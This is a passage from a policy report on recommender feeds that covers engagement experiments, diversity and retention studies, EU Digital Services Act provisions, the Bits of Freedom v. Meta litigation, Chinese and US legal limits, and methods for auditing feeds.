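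Smaller changes can also reduce a platform's revenue. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an extension hid toxic posts from some of 742 desktop users. The extension removed only 7% of posts, comments and replies, but those users saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. The Facebook loss was 2.3 advertisements a day. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand, that comes to about 65 cents per user over the six weeks, which would add up to a large sum across billions of accounts.

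Users also spent 1.8 minutes more a day on other websites, mostly other social media. A platform that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't may therefore lose visitors to them, while the rivals' users benefit from the less toxic posts that the platform's own users then write. This is an argument for rules that bind all platforms, since people would have fewer places to find the hidden posts if every platform hid them.

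In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet there was suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, while profanity made no such difference.

Re-ranking on live feeds changed time spent much less than hiding toxic posts did, so a remedy need not be this costly.

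### Whether variety keeps people coming back

Platforms care about retention (whether people keep returning) as well as activity on a given day. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which these diverged. Facebook removed some quality rules, chiefly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

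Tests for launching a new feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to the workshop. A team using that schedule would have concluded that both Facebook's quality rules and YouTube's demotion were mistakes. Some of the apparent conflict between profit and quality may come from stopping tests too early.

Clickbait differs from one-sidedness, and the evidence on variety is more mixed. In spring 2019, Spotify showed ten podcast recommendations to 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast there. It based some users' recommendations on their music history and showed the others what was popular in their age group, gender and country. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that personalization raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they heard, a measure of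 variety, was 11.5% lower with personalization. This second comparison is not strictly causal, because personalization also changed who started listening.

On those figures, a manager with a two-week horizon would choose narrow recommendations. Over the longer term, however, Lalmas and co-authors (2020), also using Spotify data, found that people who listened to more varied music were more likely to stay and to become paying subscribers. They also found that people listened to less varied music through recommendations than when they chose it themselves. But varied listeners may simply be keener on music, in which case more varied recommendations would not make people stay.

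The kind of variety also matters. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which analyses use of Pinterest, distinguishes light contact with many categories from deep exploration of several. Both were positively associated with users returning, but once the analysis corrected for how much each user had seen, the association turned negative for light contact and stayed positive for deep exploration. A re-ranker that scattered one item from every category through a feed would mostly produce light contact.

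The strongest counterexample to the incentive argument comes from Kuaishou, which has put an in-process remedy into its live service. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ConAlign*, give a commercial reason: users with a wider range of interests are more likely to stay on the platform. The method works as follows:

1. In a small share of requests, insert one randomly chosen video at a random place in the feed and record the reaction.
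2. Train one network on the ordinary log and a second on the reactions to random videos, which do not reflect the recommender's earlier choices.
3. Wherever the first network predicts better, pull the second network's internal representation towards the first's.
4. Rank videos by the second network's scores.

The second network's training objective is

loss = error on random videos + λ × distance from the first network.

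Raising λ here keeps the new recommender closer to the old one and protects accuracy, so λ has the opposite role from a diversity penalty. In a large live test, long-term engagement and the range of users' interests increased. Kuaishou measures that range by the number of categories a user responds well to in a week, so the result does not show that anyone saw more opposing political views.

A small live test of another recommender suggests the opposite. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports that over 53 days, people clicked on 62.1% of recommendations with extra diversity and 65.4% without it. The test did not measure whether people came back.

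Platforms thus have commercial reasons to remove junk and widen the range of topics, and may do both in-process without any law. They have much less commercial reason to show people opposing political views. No retention study cited here tested the effect of doing so, and Twitter users' stated preferences leaned towards their own side. If governments want users to see more opposing views than they ask for, they will probably have to require platforms to show them.

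### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommenders more directly than most laws. Its provisions apply differently to in-process and post-processing interventions, though it does not use those terms.

| Provision | Requirement | Kind it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria and, where there are several feeds, let users switch easily | Both, through disclosure and choice |
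| Article 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling | In-process |
| Article 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, civic discourse and media pluralism | Both |
| Article 35 | Reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting recommenders | Whichever the platform chooses |

Article 27 applies to nearly all online platforms except those run by small firms. The other three apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

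A platform cannot meet Article 38 by re-ranking its usual feed, because the underlying scores would still come from a profile of the user. It has to order items another way, such as by time or overall popularity. This is an in-process requirement, but it does not guarantee variety. On X, the chronological feed showed Democrats fewer conservative posts than the algorithmic one did, and YouTube's French news section was lopsided even for browsers with no history.

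Article 38 also leaves the profiled feed as the default, and few people change such settings. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. In one comparison at Meta, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission could in principle find that one-sided feeds endanger civic discourse and that a platform has done too little about them. The platform could still choose its own remedy, such as a re-ranker or a new objective, and could cite the field experiments to argue that the harm is unproven.

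Enforcement has concentrated on other matters. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned misleading verification badges, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to include the risks of the platform's recommender and its switch to one based on Grok. Its preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 do address personalized recommendations, but as a cause of compulsive use. Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that the Commission has issued no official guidance on how to design the controls in Article 27, and that in August 2025 it was still seeking outside experts to model how users interact with recommenders.

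### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

A Dutch court addressed user control before the Commission did. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. The feeds without profiling also lacked some of the usual functions.

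On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that this breached Articles 27 and 38. It held that moving between sections of an app is not a decision to turn profiling back on, and that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The judge ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and make the no-profiling option easy to reach. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* (2025) gives the penalty as €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million.

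Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It got the deadline postponed to the end of December and introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users did not see them until at least mid-March. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta was contesting only whether the case had been urgent enough for the fast procedure. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but not their findings of fact. Fabbri argues that a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how the articles apply across the EU, while one for Meta might let it restore the old design.

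Under the ruling, a user's choice to refuse the profiled feed stays in place, but the profiled feed itself does not change. The case also gives some reason for caution about platforms' claims that a change is impossible, since Meta delivered this one in half the shortest time it had estimated.

### China's campaign against "information cocoons"

Chinese officials and researchers often call a filter bubble an "information cocoon". Article 17 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, requires platforms to let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the labels attached to them. Article 12 also encourages providers to remove duplicate content and spread similar items apart, which is close to what a re-ranker does. Article 8 applies to the model itself, requiring companies to review their algorithms and data regularly and banning models that lead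 users into addiction or excessive spending.

In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies began a three-month campaign that put information cocoons first on its list of problems. They told platforms to build mechanisms against these cocoons, make recommendations more varied, and stop pushing very similar content to keep people hooked. The notice set no minimum level of variety and prescribed no method, so a platform could respond with either in-process or post-processing interventions.

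Article 11 of China's 2022 rules requires platforms to put content in line with "mainstream values" in prominent places, such as the first screen and lists of trending topics, so political balance is not the goal. A feed can meet both this requirement and the one for variety by mixing sport, cooking, science and official news. Its topic entropy would rise while its range of political views stayed narrow or shrank. The rules show that a state can require variety, but they also show why critics worry about letting it decide which kinds count.

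### Constitutional limits in the United States

American governments have much less room to require balance. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms moderate and order posts, partly because legislators believed the platforms suppressed conservative views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. The majority also explained that the First Amendment protects a platform's compiling and ordering of other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere with this expression "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

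A law that required 20% of the articles in every feed to present opposing views would probably fail under that reasoning. Whether the platform met the quota through training or a re-ranker would not matter, because the objection is to the government's purpose.

The Court left open how it would treat algorithms that respond only to what users do, without regard to any content standards. A recommender trained purely on clicks might therefore receive less protection than one whose designers add a rule about quality or variety. If courts accept this distinction, a platform that adopts a diversity rule would strengthen its claim to be exercising editorial judgement, and states would find it easier to restrict engagement-based feeds than to demand balanced ones. California has tried restriction, with a law that limits personalized feeds for minors. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let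 most of the law stand for the time being, because the industry had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive.

US rules modelled on Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act might survive a First Amendment challenge, because they let users choose and favour no viewpoint. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2019 Senate bill that did not become law, would have required platforms to offer a version of each feed that used no personal data except what users had knowingly provided for that purpose. Disclosure duties also face limits. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and extremism.

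### What an outsider can verify

A legal duty is effective only to the extent that someone can check compliance. Some checks require only a phone. To test compliance with the Dutch court's order, a user can select the feed without profiling, close the app, and reopen it to see whether the choice was kept. A basic test of Article 38 needs two accounts that follow the same people but have watched very different videos. If the feed doesn't use profiling, both accounts should receive nearly the same list.

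Outsiders can measure how one-sided a feed is by sampling it with automated accounts or volunteers' browsers. Suppose a rule required 20% of the political posts in a feed to come from the side opposite the user's. An auditor could estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points from 1,600 posts, if each post were an independent draw. But posts in one person's feed resemble one another, so the auditor would need many accounts, not just many posts. The auditor would also have to defend the labels that assign each post to a side.

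Sampling feeds works equally well for in-process and post-processing interventions but, as the four-article example showed, it cannot reveal which one a platform used. An outsider can therefore verify that a feed contains enough opposing posts, but not that the platform changed its training objective as promised.

Outside researchers have tracked how engagement changed while Facebook demoted politics. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) compared 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations with posts by 21 pages for shops, restaurants, sports leagues and similar organizations. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78%, although news organizations did not post less, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. Low-quality sources lost the most, and they also gained the most when Meta ended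 the policy in 2025. The internal finding that high-quality publishers suffered more may differ because the internal documents counted views during an earlier period, whereas Talaga and colleagues counted reactions over several years.

The comparison with other pages is good evidence that Facebook did something to news in particular, but weaker evidence of what it did. Talaga and colleagues found 11 points at which the trend changed and compared them with a list of 399 Meta announcements over nine years. That is about one every eight days, so almost any date falls near an announcement. The data cannot separate the effect of the lower weight on comments from that of the end of the news tab or other changes around the same time.

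An inspector with inside access can audit a re-ranker more easily than a training penalty, because they can record each list before and after re-ranking. For a training penalty, they can read λ in the code, but to see what the penalty does they need a second model trained on the same data with λ set to zero. Published code is not a substitute for inside access, since it can be incomplete, as X's releases were when they left out weights.

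Platforms often have something close to that second model already. Many keep a random group of users on an older version of the feed for six to twelve months to measure the effect of a team's changes, and Facebook's group without some of the quality rules ran for at least two years. Comparing such a group with other users would show the effect of either kind of intervention, including any effect through the feedback loop. The DSA lets the Commission demand access to a large platform's data and algorithms, and Article 40 allows approved researchers to request data for studying systemic risks. Platforms can ask for changes to such a request if it would expose trade secrets, and the results of their long-running tests are likely to be among the secrets they guard most closely.
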